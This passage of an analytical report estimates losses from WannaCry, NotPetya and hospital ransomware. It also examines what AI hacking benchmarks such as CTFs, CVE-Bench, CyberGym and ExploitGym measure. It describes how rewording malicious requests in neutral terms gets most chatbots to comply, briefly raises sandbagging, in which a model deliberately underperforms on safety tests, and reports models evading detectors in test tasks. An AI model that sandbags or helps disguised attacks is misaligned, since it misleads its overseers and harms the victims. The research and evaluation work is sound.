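Most cyberattacks are far too small for Johansmeyer's list. Testing the claim that cyber harm is diffuse would mean comparing the yearly total of these small losses with the largest single events. The available totals are poor because victims are spread over many countries and often don't disclose attacks. In the survey by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI, a fifth of the organizations said they did not report every intrusion to the police. The surveyed organizations also had no common way of pricing their employees' time. The two figures for 2003 differ thirtyfold largely because of the methods used.

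Counting only reported losses gives a firmer but much narrower figure. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* (2020) examined the 100 largest cyber incidents of the previous five years in a commercial database and found $18 billion in reported losses, averaging $3.6 billion a year and $180 million per incident. The yearly figure is a minimum because it omits smaller incidents and unreported losses.

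NotPetya alone cost about $10 billion, more than half as much as those 100 incidents combined, though the two figures probably overlap. Losses in Ukraine were even more concentrated. An article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative puts the economic harm from cyberattacks on the country between 2013 and 2020 at about $720 million, of which as much as $560 million came from NotPetya. Although cyberattacks are diffuse when counted by incident, a single worm can cause greater financial losses than years of other large attacks.

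Many small losses could still add up to more than either. The tens of billions of dollars a year that Karnofsky thought plausible would equal the damage from several NotPetyas, even if no single attack were large enough to make the list.

### How WannaCry and NotPetya spread

The two worms of 2017 are the best evidence on large single events, because they are recent and well studied. Both relied on EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and used in secret for at least five years. It let an attacker take complete control of a computer over a network without any action by the user. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. Microsoft had already issued a patch, so the flaw was no longer a zero-day, but many people had not installed it.

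North Korea released WannaCry in May 2017. The worm searched for unpatched computers, copied itself to them, encrypted their files and demanded a ransom. It infected about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours. Its victims included England's National Health Service (NHS) and the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, where it reached 90 percent of systems. Very few victims paid, and the attackers had no way to tell which computer a payment was for.

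WannaCry stopped because of a kill switch in its own code. Before encrypting anything, it tried to contact a gibberish web address, and it did no further damage if a live page answered. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, found the address and registered it for a small fee. It is unclear why the attackers included the kill switch. Hutchins sees signs that the worm escaped before it was ready, but the attackers may also have wanted a way to control its spread.

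Halstead and Righetti found no rigorous estimate of WannaCry's total cost, so they made two of their own. They got an upper limit of $4 billion by multiplying the number of infections by NotPetya's cost per computer, about $17,000. WannaCry did less damage to each computer, so the real figure should be lower. They got a second estimate of around $1 billion by scaling up a published estimate of £6 million for English hospitals and clinics. The £6 million is a weak basis, because the British government put the cost to the NHS at £92 million, about fifteen times as much. They consider $1 billion to $4 billion credible and use about $1 billion as their headline figure.

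NotPetya followed on June 27. It spread through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukraine required businesses to use for tax reporting, so foreign companies with a Ukrainian branch had the program too. Besides EternalBlue, the worm used Mimikatz, a tool that collects passwords from a computer's memory. It could enter one unpatched computer, find an administrator's password there, and use it to log in to patched ones, so one careless office could expose a whole company. Millions of systems still lacked the patch even after the publicity about WannaCry (Columbia SIPA, 2022).

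NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but its makers had kept no way to decrypt the files. A Ukrainian official said that about 10 percent of the country's computers failed on the day of the attack and that about half of those were beyond repair. The worm infected 70 percent of the computers at the Ukrainian post office and every Windows system in one American hospital network.

The shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on one computer in its Ukrainian operation, and from there NotPetya spread through its global network. Its terminals in New York and New Jersey had to use paper documents. The company reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Meanwhile its staff handled most of the business by hand, and volume fell by only 20 percent. Manual work limited the harm, as it had at the Ukrainian power companies, but Maersk was also lucky. It came close to losing all its data, and one crucial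 server in Ghana survived only because a power cut had taken it offline before the worm arrived.

### Where the $10 billion figure comes from

The usual figure for NotPetya's cost, $10 billion, comes from Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time. He published no calculation. Other estimates vary widely, and RAND researchers gave a range of $3 billion to $57 billion. Three economists in the US Federal Reserve System did the most careful work. In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) added up the losses of companies the worm hit and then looked for further losses among their customers and suppliers.

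The figures for direct losses come from a search of American securities filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles. The search found eight large listed companies that had reported costs and whose trading partners could be traced. Together they lost $1.8 billion, including $670 million at the drug company Merck, $400 million at the delivery company FedEx and $300 million at Maersk.

For the indirect losses, they identified 233 customers and 320 suppliers of those eight companies. They compared each one with similar firms that had no such connection. Suppose two American makers of medical equipment are the same size, and one ships with Maersk while the other uses a rival that the worm missed. If their profits moved together before June 2017 and then separated, the separation is probably due to the attack. Economists call this a difference-in-differences method, and its basic calculation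 is:

Effect = (affected firms after − affected firms before) − (comparison firms after − comparison firms before)

Affected customers' average profit before interest and tax, as a share of their assets, fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to firms in the same country, industry and size group. That is a quarter of the typical ratio. The drop amounts to a conservatively estimated $7.3 billion of lost profit, four times the direct loss.

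Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the attacked firms' suppliers or on their customers' customers, so the measurable damage went no further than direct customers. Customers that had at least five suppliers in the same industry as the attacked one lost no profit. Others used cash reserves and bank credit to maintain investment and employment. This supports the objection that firms recover from cyberattacks, at least when the rest of the economy is working normally.

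Direct and indirect losses together come to $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars. There are several reasons to think this is too high. When Maersk could not carry a container, a rival may have carried it, so the loss to the economy would be smaller than Maersk's loss. Customers may also have lost sales to firms in the comparison group, in which case the gap between the two groups would exaggerate the loss to the economy. Some sales were delayed rather than lost. The skin-care company Beiersdorf said that €35 million of its sales moved to the next quarter. Several of the eight companies also counted lost revenue, which is more than lost profit because a company that makes fewer goods also spends less on making them.

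However, Crosignani and colleagues left out all Ukrainian companies, although Ukraine had about 75 percent of the infections. They also left out governments, hospitals and privately held companies. Halstead and Righetti adjusted the figure for the missing Ukrainian infections and for Ukraine's lower incomes, and got about $17 billion. They got only $2.6 billion for the world when they started instead from a Ukrainian minister's claim that the country lost 0.5 percent of its GDP. They trust the minister's claim less and conclude that the cost was on the order of $10 billion.

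Even the careful study's estimate has changed. When the study first appeared, Roland (2020), in *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*, reported a customer loss twice as large as the one in the 2021 revision. It is fairly safe to say that NotPetya cost more than $1 billion and much less than $100 billion, but more precise claims deserve little weight.

### Deaths in hospitals

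Patients can die when ransomware disables a hospital. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) provide the best measurement of this harm in *Hacked to Pieces?*. They linked a database of ransomware attacks on American hospitals to claims from Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers people over 65. They then compared the attacked hospitals with hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later. This is better than comparing them with all other hospitals, which may differ from attacked ones in size or security.

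In the first week of a ransomware attack on a hospital, the number of patients fell by 17 to 24 percent, then recovered within three weeks. The death rate among patients already in the hospital when the attack began rose by 34 to 38 percent, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). These patients were admitted before anyone knew about the attack, so it could not have affected which patients came in. During an attack, ambulances take new patients elsewhere, so those who still arrive may be more or less ill than usual.

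The relative increase in deaths is large, but the total is small. SecureWorld (2024), reporting an earlier version of the research, says about three in 100 Medicare patients normally die in the hospital, and about four in 100 during an attack. The researchers estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021, or about ten a year. The true number is probably higher, since the estimate leaves out patients with other insurance.

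An older Vanderbilt University study covered data breaches of all kinds, not only ransomware. Krebs on Security (2019) reports that the researchers compared more than 3,000 hospitals, about a tenth of which had suffered a breach. They found as many as 36 additional deaths per 10,000 heart attacks each year at the breached hospitals. Patients with a suspected heart attack also waited 2.7 minutes longer there for an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The researchers linked the delay to steps hospitals took after the breach, such as new login procedures that could slow doctors down. This is weaker evidence about cyberattacks than the ransomware study, because stealing records does not in itself stop machines from working.

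Both studies measured harm when most hospitals were still working. A worm that disabled every hospital in a region would leave ambulances with nowhere nearby to take patients. If it struck while 50,000 Medicare patients were in the affected hospitals, one extra death per 100 patients would mean about 500 deaths. The death rate might be higher than in an attack on one hospital. Such an attack would be a major disaster, though far less deadly than a pandemic.

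### How much worse the worms could have been

The historical record may understate the danger, because both large worms did less damage than they could have. WannaCry's makers included the kill switch that stopped it. NotPetya's makers aimed it at Ukraine, and its foreign victims were mostly companies with connections there. NotPetya used EternalBlue to spread within networks but not, as WannaCry did, between them. Both worms also exploited a flaw that already had a patch, so they could not use it against updated computers.

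Halstead and Righetti made several rough estimates of what happens without these limits. The simplest assumes that WannaCry kept spreading at its early rate, doubling about every 1.2 hours:

Infections after *t* more hours = 230,000 × 2^(*t*/1.2)

Six more hours would bring the number to about 8 million, and twelve to about 248 million. At the same cost per computer, the damage would be $66 billion after six hours and $2.2 trillion after twelve. The calculation also assumes that nobody had installed the patch. The doubling would have had to stop soon after twelve hours, because only about 400 million computers ran versions of Windows old enough to be vulnerable.

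Two other estimates start from NotPetya's damage to Ukraine. If a worm cost the world 0.5 percent of its GDP, the loss would be $408 billion, but this relies on the minister's doubtful claim. If a worm ruined 5 percent of the world's 2 billion computers, 100 million would need replacing. Halstead and Righetti assume $500 per computer and give a total of $25 billion, which appears to be a slip, since 100 million times $500 is $50 billion. Neither replacement total includes business lost while the computers were down.

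The trillion-dollar results are not credible, as Halstead and Righetti themselves say. A worm cannot keep doubling, because more and more of the computers it finds are already infected. Halstead and Righetti expect its spread to slow sharply once it has reached a third to a half of the vulnerable machines, which gives defenders time to disconnect the rest. Costs also grow more slowly than infections. A company may have to close after losing a tenth of its computers, so losing the rest adds less to the cost. The method for cleaning one million computers also works on the next million. An attacker could partly avoid the defenders' response by making the worm wait silently before doing damage, but such a worm is harder to write.

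The insurance market Lloyd's built more detailed scenarios in 2019. In all three, an employee opens an email attachment infected with a worm, which spreads through the company and then mails itself to everyone in the victims' address books.

| | Mildest scenario | Middle scenario | Worst scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's devices running a vulnerable system | 43% | 97% | 97% |
| Companies infected | 250,000 | 501,000 | 613,000 |
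| What the worm does | Encrypts data | Encrypts data | Encrypts data and deletes backups |
| Direct loss | $59 billion | $110 billion | $133 billion |
| Indirect loss | $26 billion | $49 billion | $60 billion |
| Total | $85 billion | $159 billion | $193 billion |

Most of the loss comes from interrupted business, and ransom payments add only $1 billion to $2 billion. The number of encrypted computers ranges from about 30 million to perhaps 73 million, and the cost per computer is about $2,600 to $2,800, far below the $17,000 for NotPetya. Lloyd's gives little basis for some of its assumptions, including how long businesses stay closed. It may also have underestimated the spread, since an exploit like EternalBlue can spread without anyone opening an attachment. Loss estimates for extreme cyber events can vary tenfold depending on assumptions, such as those about recovery, according to the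 American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*.

Halstead and Righetti estimate that a worm released today would cause $10 billion to $150 billion in damage. The top of the range is close to the middle Lloyd's scenario. They treat it as a rough limit because defenses have improved since 2017. Microsoft knew of no Windows 10 computer that WannaCry had infected, and current security software can detect a machine that suddenly starts scanning a network, even if the exploit is new. A successful worm would therefore have to be more sophisticated than WannaCry or NotPetya. The bottom of the range matches their estimate for NotPetya, and they give no separate argument for it. Their risk model allows damages as low as $1 billion, which seems wiser, since a worm may fail or do only as much harm as WannaCry did.

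All these estimates concern worms that damage data. Lloyd's has also published scenarios with larger losses from other kinds of attack. Johansmeyer cites a 2015 scenario in which an attack blacks out the northeastern United States and costs $243 billion to more than $1 trillion, and a 2023 scenario in which an attack on the financial system costs $3.5 trillion over five years. He finds both hard to believe because they extrapolate so far beyond anything that has happened. The power cuts in Ukraine lasted hours, which gives some support to his doubts about the blackout scenario. The record of worms can neither confirm nor rule out either scenario, because no worm has yet caused a long blackout or stopped a financial system.

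### Measured against the thresholds

The table below compares the main estimates with California's threshold of $1 billion and OpenAI's of $100 billion. The figures are in the prices of different years, but adjusting them for inflation would not change the comparison much.

| Event or scenario | Estimated loss | Above $1 billion? | Above $100 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoBig, 2003 | $0.5–37 billion | Uncertain | No |
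| WannaCry, 2017 | $1–4 billion | Probably | No |
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | Yes | No |
| Worm released today (Halstead and Righetti) | $10–150 billion | Yes | Only near the top of the range |
| Lloyd's worm scenarios | $85–193 billion | Yes | In two of the three |

Past cyberattacks show that losses can reach $1 billion, but they don't settle whether losses could reach $100 billion. Worst-case estimates fall on both sides of $100 billion, and doubling or halving the assumed business interruption would move most of them across that threshold. A worm that costs more than $100 billion can't reasonably be ruled out, but it would be unreasonable to expect a leaked exploit to lead to one. The EternalBlue leak was very nearly a test of this, and it led to total losses on the order of $10 billion.

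### Whether a large diffuse total should count

How much a developer spends on preventing misuse should depend on total losses, and it would be strange to ignore $10 billion of damage because no single victim lost very much. The argument is stronger for deaths in hospitals, which occur a few at a time and can't be reversed.

The same total loss usually does more damage when it arrives all at once. After NotPetya, customers could turn to other suppliers and borrow from banks, because most suppliers and banks were working normally. The same losses spread over ten years would have strained customers even less. An attack that hit most suppliers in an industry together would leave customers with few alternatives, and there would be too few repair crews to fix everything in the same week. Governments and companies also have time to respond to harm that is spread over time. They can change their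 laws, insurance terms or security as ransomware losses rise from year to year, but a catastrophe may do most of its damage before anyone can learn from it.

A rule that counted every large total of small thefts as a catastrophe would also apply to many ordinary technologies, such as email and cryptocurrency, which have each helped criminals steal large sums in small amounts. Such totals therefore seem a poor basis for listing cyber as a catastrophic risk, though they are a good reason for monitoring, ordinary safeguards and help for victims. Developers who cite yearly losses should say whether they are arguing for the listing or for these other measures.

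The line between them is not always clear, because one flaw can lead to thousands of separate thefts. In 2023, criminals used a vulnerability in MOVEit, a program for transferring files, to steal data from many otherwise unrelated organizations. The breaches had one cause and happened close together, and Johansmeyer counts them as one event. He puts the cost at $1 billion, though published estimates ran as high as $15.8 billion. If AI agents let attackers use a new flaw against thousands of organizations before a patch is available, counting each theft separately would obscure the fact that the losses had one source and came too fast for the usual means of recovery.

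## What capture-the-flag and benchmark scores measure

The losses in the historical record come from attacks that people planned and carried out, whereas evidence about AI models comes mostly from tests, many of them capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs). Knowing what an agent has to do to score helps in judging the objection that such puzzles are weak evidence about attacks on hardened systems.

### How an agent solves a CTF task

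Google DeepMind's procedure is fairly typical. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, tested a Gemini model on 50 new CTF tasks. One of the easier tasks targeted a website with a common flaw that lets visitors send their own commands to its database. The agent received a goal, a description of the environment and instructions for using a shell, which is a program that runs typed commands. It proposed a command, the test software ran it and returned the output, and the agent used that output to choose the next command. This continued until the agent found the flag or reached its limit of 30 commands.

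The flag was an unguessable string. A run counted as a success if the string appeared anywhere in the agent's commands, their output or the agent's own text. The agent succeeded on the website task in 44 percent of its attempts. Simple scoring is a large part of the format's appeal. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) explains that an agent has either captured the flag or it hasn't, so a program can grade the attempts quickly.

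The Gemini model solved 12 of the 50 tasks (24 percent) at least once, but only 209 of its 1,270 attempts (16 percent) succeeded. The share of tasks solved matters more if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, while the share of successful attempts matters more if the first mistake would raise the alarm.

### What a captured flag leaves out

A CTF task specifies the agent's target and typically involves one machine or a handful. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that a company's network may contain thousands of machines, each set up differently, and an intruder has to map them and decide which are worth attacking.

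In most CTFs nobody is watching, so an agent isn't penalized for clumsy commands. Some of Google DeepMind's tasks are a partial exception, because the agent had to search or encrypt a large file system without setting off a detection program. It succeeded in 50 percent of the searches and 44 percent of the encryption runs when it could see how the detector worked, but in only 5 and 10 percent when it could not. Real intruders seldom get to read the detector's rules, and they also face people who can disconnect a machine or reset a password. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* therefore calls for tests with active defenders.

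A CTF also ends when the agent reads the flag, before any lasting damage could occur. The hackers who cut power at the substation near Kyiv in 2016 could have read any flag stored on its computers, so their attack would have earned full marks in a CTF, even though power was soon restored. CTFs do not test whether a victim has backups or can work by hand, so they provide no evidence for or against the objection that cyber harm is recoverable.

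These omissions mostly make a CTF easier than a real attack, but some of the rules make it harder. A real gang isn't limited to 30 commands, and it can buy a stolen password or phone an employee and ask for one. Google DeepMind kept its exploitation tasks narrow partly to rule out solutions such as stealing login details, because it wanted to measure exploitation alone.

### From a capability to a risk

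In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), Lukošiūtė and Swanda of Cisco develop the measurement objection into a general argument. They start from how engineers in other fields assess risk, which is to identify a hazard and then estimate its frequency and consequences. Building a hacking benchmark means choosing a hazard. The score helps estimate frequency, since attackers are more likely to use a tool that works. But frequency also depends on whether attackers want the tool, and the score contains no information about consequences.

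Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to adopt an AI tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many more targets at once, requires little skill, or gets past existing defenses at least as well as their current methods. The consequences depend on who adopts it, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and how many new attackers it enables.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite an earlier example of research running far ahead of real attacks. A 2013 paper showed that tiny, calculated changes to a picture can fool image-recognition software, and more than 7,700 later papers that cite it are about such techniques. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case in which an attacker had used these calculated changes to harm a working product. People who want to fool a camera tend to use simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

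To show how their framework changes a conclusion, they applied it to a simple form of misuse, in which an attacker asks a chatbot for help with small technical problems. They wrote 100 questions based on ATT&CK, a standard public catalog of attackers' techniques. Each question had an "intent" version that stated the malicious purpose and a "prompt" version that asked for the same kind of help in neutral terms. For example, in one intent the user asks for help debugging code for a named smuggling technique, and in the matching prompt the user says only that the code has a bug and isn't saving its file. They ran the questions five times on three leading models of the time, along with 40 openly criminal requests from HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests.

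| Model | Complied with HarmBench requests | Complied with intents | Complied with prompts | Answered prompts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 81% | 90% | 33% |

The models refused most of the crude requests and answered nearly all the neutral ones. Developers can't easily fix this by training models to refuse more, because innocent people ask the same questions. For example, someone who asks how to wipe a disk beyond recovery may be destroying evidence or preparing to sell an old laptop.

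Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the danger as moderate, though the compliance and accuracy figures alone might suggest a serious one. The chatbots made attackers somewhat faster and helped them learn known techniques, but did not let them attack many more targets, cut their costs dramatically, or get around defenses in new ways. Attackers had to know enough to ask the right questions, so complete novices still could not carry out a whole attack. State-backed hackers used chatbots to speed up methods they already had.

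The rating depends on judgment at nearly every step. Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend comparing AI with the tools attackers already use, but they report their own accuracy figures without that baseline, so the figures don't show how many of the questions an attacker could have answered with a search engine. None of the 100 prompts covers breaking into a network or moving from one machine to another within it. The rating applies only to chatbots that answer questions. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote that they would worry more about a freely downloadable model with much higher accuracy and no safety training, or about automation of the steps in a ransomware attack that follow the break-in. Agents can now do much of that work, so the moderate rating doesn't apply to them, although the framework can still be used to assess them.

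They think more highly of tests that isolate skills attackers are known to use, such as the Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB) (Anurin et al., 2024). Its results are easier to relate to real operations than a general CTF score. Despite its name, 3CB measures offensive skills, not how much harm they would do. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of such tests, likewise concludes that their scores do not share a common scale and do not estimate the probability of a real incident.

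### How the design of a benchmark changes its scores

Several newer benchmarks use flaws from real software instead of invented puzzles. Their scores still depend heavily on how researchers choose the flaws, what they tell the agent, and what they count as a success.

The choice of flaws matters because early studies used whatever examples the researchers had collected. In his talk *CVE-Bench* (2025), the computer scientist Daniel Kang asked whether AI could exploit 60 percent of real-world vulnerabilities, as earlier test sets, including his own laboratory's, had suggested. To build a more representative sample, his team considered every entry in the US government's vulnerability database from a six-week period in 2024 (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, *CVE-Bench*, 2025). They kept the 40 flaws that were critical, affected free, open-source web applications and could be reproduced. Each flaw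 took them 5 to 24 hours to set up and exploit.

The agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could succeed in any of eight ways, such as crashing the site, logging in as its administrator or reading a secret table in its database. In the "zero-day" version of each task they had to find the flaw themselves, and in the "one-day" version they received its public description. Kang put the best results at about 10 percent without the description and 15 percent with it. The figures vary between publications, but all are far below 60 percent. One version of the paper gives 13 and 25 percent, while *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later study that used the benchmark, lists the original results as at most 10 and 12.5 percent.

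CVE-Bench also provides direct evidence that skill at CTFs may not transfer. One of the three agent programs that Zhu and colleagues tested had been designed for Cybench, a widely used set of 40 CTF tasks. It solved only 2.5 percent of the one-day tasks in five attempts, although it used the same model as the others. It was built for tasks with a clear target, but the CVE-Bench tasks required exploration. A general-purpose agent program did best. The third program owed much of its success to an existing free tool that automates attacks on databases, which somewhat supports the objection that AI adds little to what attackers already have.

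Grading errors can matter as much as the tasks. Kang said that more than half the tasks in some agent benchmarks are faulty. *CyberEvolver* reports that auditors found problems with how the original version of CVE-Bench judged success, and that later versions changed the rules. Under one of these changes, uploading a file no longer counted as success, and the agent had to run its own code on the target.

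CyberGym covers many more flaws, with 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 software projects, but requires less of the agent. The agent receives the source code and a description of a flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. In many cases this just crashes the program, and an attacker would still have to turn the crash into an exploit. When *CyberGym* (2025) appeared, the best agents succeeded about 20 percent of the time. Some of their attempts also exposed flaws that nobody had been looking for, including 34 zero-days.

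*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) continues from where CyberGym stops, testing whether an agent can turn a flaw into a working exploit. Its 898 tasks are based on real flaws in ordinary programs, in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent receives an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to build the exploit. To prove success, it must retrieve a flag that it could read only by running code with privileges it should not have. Academics designed the benchmark, with advice and help from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

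Wang and colleagues also required the agent to have used the assigned flaw, which an AI judge decides by reading the record of each successful run. They checked two such judges against human experts on 58 runs. One agreed with the experts on all 58, and the other on 56. This requirement changes the results considerably, as does switching on standard protections, such as placing a program's data at unpredictable memory addresses.

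| What counts as a success | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing the flag by any route, protections off | 226 (25%) | 210 (23%) |
| Using the assigned flaw, protections off | 157 (17%) | 120 (13%) |
| Using the assigned flaw, protections on | 45 (5%) | 21 (2%) |

Wang and colleagues use the middle row as their main result because it allows a fair comparison between models and helps defenders judge how serious a given flaw is. An attacker would not care which flaw let them in, so the top row, where the two models score almost the same, may be more relevant to misuse. But most real computers have the protections switched on, and under those conditions Mythos Preview's score falls by more than two-thirds. Even that setting is much easier to attack than a hardened system, because the software still has an unpatched flaw, the agent has an input that triggers it, and no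 defender responds.

The information an agent is given can affect its score just as much. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), agents succeeded in 37 of 495 attempts (7.5 percent) without an example input that triggers the flaw, and in 113 of 495 (22.8 percent) with one. Much of the apparent disagreement about how well AI can hack is about test settings like these.

### Which tests the newest models have saturated

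A test is saturated when the best scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between strong models. The latest scores below come from AI World for Cybench, *CyberEvolver* for CVE-Bench, and *TrendAI ranks first on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark* (Gibson, 2026) for CyberGym. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the results on ExploitBench, another test of turning known flaws into exploits. The newest ExploitGym score is from Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026).

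| Test | Earlier score | Latest score | Saturated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 17% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 100% (Claude Mythos Preview) | Yes |
| CVE-Bench, original version | 10–25% (GPT-4o) | 90% (GPT-5.3-Codex) | Nearly |
| CyberGym | About 20% (best agents, 2025) | 97% (TrendAI) | Yes |
| ExploitBench | 78.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 100% (GPT-6 Astra) | Yes |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June–August 2026 | 5.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 39% (GPT-6 Astra) | No |
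| ExploitGym | 17% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 48.5% (GPT-6 Cyber) | No |

Scores in the same row are not always comparable. Tech Jacks Solutions notes that the original CyberGym results cover a sample of 300 tasks, while Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on all 1,507 and reported 83.1 percent. TrendAI's 97 percent is the score of a security company's specialized system, not of a model alone. A test can also saturate below 100 percent. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* argues that some of the remaining failures on CyberGym do not reflect a lack of ability. Some of the vulnerabilities in ExploitGym may be impossible to exploit, so its highest achievable score is unknown.

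The two ExploitBench rows show why a perfect score may partly reflect memorization. The flaws in the original test had been public for some time, so descriptions of them, or even working exploits, may have been in the models' training data. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws of the previous three months, and GPT-6 Astra's score dropped from 100 to 39 percent. The newer flaws may also be harder, and the two scores alone can't show how much of the drop comes from difficulty and how much from memorization. But memorization can't explain all the progress, since Astra did about seven times as well as its predecessor on the recent flaws. It also found and used two zero-days during the test.

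Saturated tests can hide differences between models. Some people compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 on benchmarks that both had nearly completed and found little difference. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the gap in exploit development became clear only on unsaturated tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

Models can still score low under harder conditions. BB Arena gives agents 100 private web tasks without source code or hints, and counts a task as solved only if the agent completes all four stages of the attack. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, the leader in late November, solved 22. The benchmark's makers also sell training data for AI security, so they have some incentive to show that models have much left to learn.

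### When a low score is evidence of safety

Goemans and colleagues give a good reason to think CTF scores are useful. They propose a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, like those engineers write for nuclear plants and railways. Their safety case is an inability argument, which tries to show that a model could not cause the harm even without safeguards.

The developer first lists ways the model might cause unacceptable harm, specifying an attacker, a method and a target for each. In one example, the model helps someone without technical expertise find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer focuses on the easiest of these routes to harm, reasoning that a model that cannot help with the easiest will not help with the harder ones. It then picks CTF tasks as proxies for the dangerous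 ability and measures how people at different skill levels perform on them. If the model cannot help the non-expert match the apprentice's score, the developer concludes that the model cannot cause harm in this way.

The simplicity of CTFs helps this argument. Suppose that anyone who could break into a water company's control system could also solve a certain set of easy puzzles. Then a model that fails the puzzles cannot break into the control system. This holds even though the puzzles have no defenders, because a model that fails without defenders would hardly do better against them. However, a model that solves the puzzles might still fail against the real company.

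The argument requires that the model fails because it lacks the ability, but there is good evidence that models also fail for other reasons. On CVE-Bench, the same GPT-4o did much better with one agent program than with another. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven tasks while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. Wang and colleagues found that the newer model often gave up early, after deciding that a flaw could not be exploited. GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the tasks on safety grounds. To guard against this, Goemans and colleagues ask testers to supply tools, refine the instructions and train the model further on similar tasks until more of this work no longer improves its performance. They also consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, though in 2024 they thought current models very unlikely to be capable of it. They recommend outside checks on the choice of tasks, because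 a developer that wants to release its model has a motive to pick tasks the model does badly on.

This reply depends on the model failing tasks, so saturation weakens it. In early 2025 Google DeepMind could still use it because its Gemini model solved none of the 12 hard tasks and only four of the 28 medium ones. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not significantly assist high-impact attacks. A perfect score does not prove that a model is dangerous, but it means the test can no longer show that the model is safe. OpenAI no longer claims that its strongest models are too weak to be dangerous, and says that GPT-6 Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework.

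Developers can write harder tests, but a model's failure on them supports only a narrower claim. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved none of the "Elite" challenges in the company's tests on real systems. That is some evidence that the model cannot yet match the best human attackers, but very little evidence about whether it could help a lone professional do the work of a criminal team, which is an easier route to serious harm. The original argument was convincing because models failed at the easiest dangerous tasks, and failure at the hardest ones is not a substitute for that evidence.

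A developer in this position has to argue from its safeguards instead. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on the ExploitGym tasks with OpenAI's standard safety filters on. The filters blocked it before it took any action in 88.2 percent of the tasks, and in the rest it got no further than reconnaissance. But they used the ordinary instructions and did not try to disguise the task's purpose. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's results with neutral wording suggest that a more careful attacker might get further, at least with small requests.

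### Tests built from recorded misuse, and early warning

One way to make CTFs less artificial is to base them on what attackers do. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence staff had collected from more than 20 countries. The researchers used these and other incident records to define seven typical attack chains. For each stage of a chain, they asked how much time, labor and expertise it takes a human attacker, and whether AI might greatly reduce those demands. They then commissioned the 50 new tasks to test the most demanding stages. The tasks were unpublished, so the model could not have seen the answers in training.

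The model solved 40 percent of the tasks on avoiding detection and 30 percent of those on developing malware, but about 11 percent of those on reconnaissance and 6 percent of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that it did better at avoiding detection because those tasks need shorter sequences of exact commands. Most research had concentrated on exploitation, where this model was weakest, and a benchmark of exploitation alone would have missed its higher scores on the other tasks.

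Basing tests on real attacks rather than student competition puzzles partly answers the measurement objection, because it gives a reason to think the tested skills matter to attackers. But the tasks are still CTFs and have most of the same omissions. The records show what attackers have asked AI to do, much of it mundane, like researching published flaws or fixing scripts, and they can't include uses that nobody has tried yet. Rodriguez and colleagues also propose measuring how far a model cuts an attacker's costs, which would come closer to measuring uplift, but the main results they report are solve rates.

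Lukošiūtė and Swanda raise another objection to their own position. Nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, so it may be wise to test many of them and watch for sudden gains, even if no single score measures risk. They accept that their framework probably misses important factors, but reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities somehow.

The record since then favors broad testing. Scores on CyberGym rose from about 20 percent to 97 percent in 14 months, and over the same period models went from finding a few dozen zero-days to finding thousands of severe flaws in widely used software. Anyone following the scores had reason to expect such an increase, but could not have predicted from them how much damage it might do.

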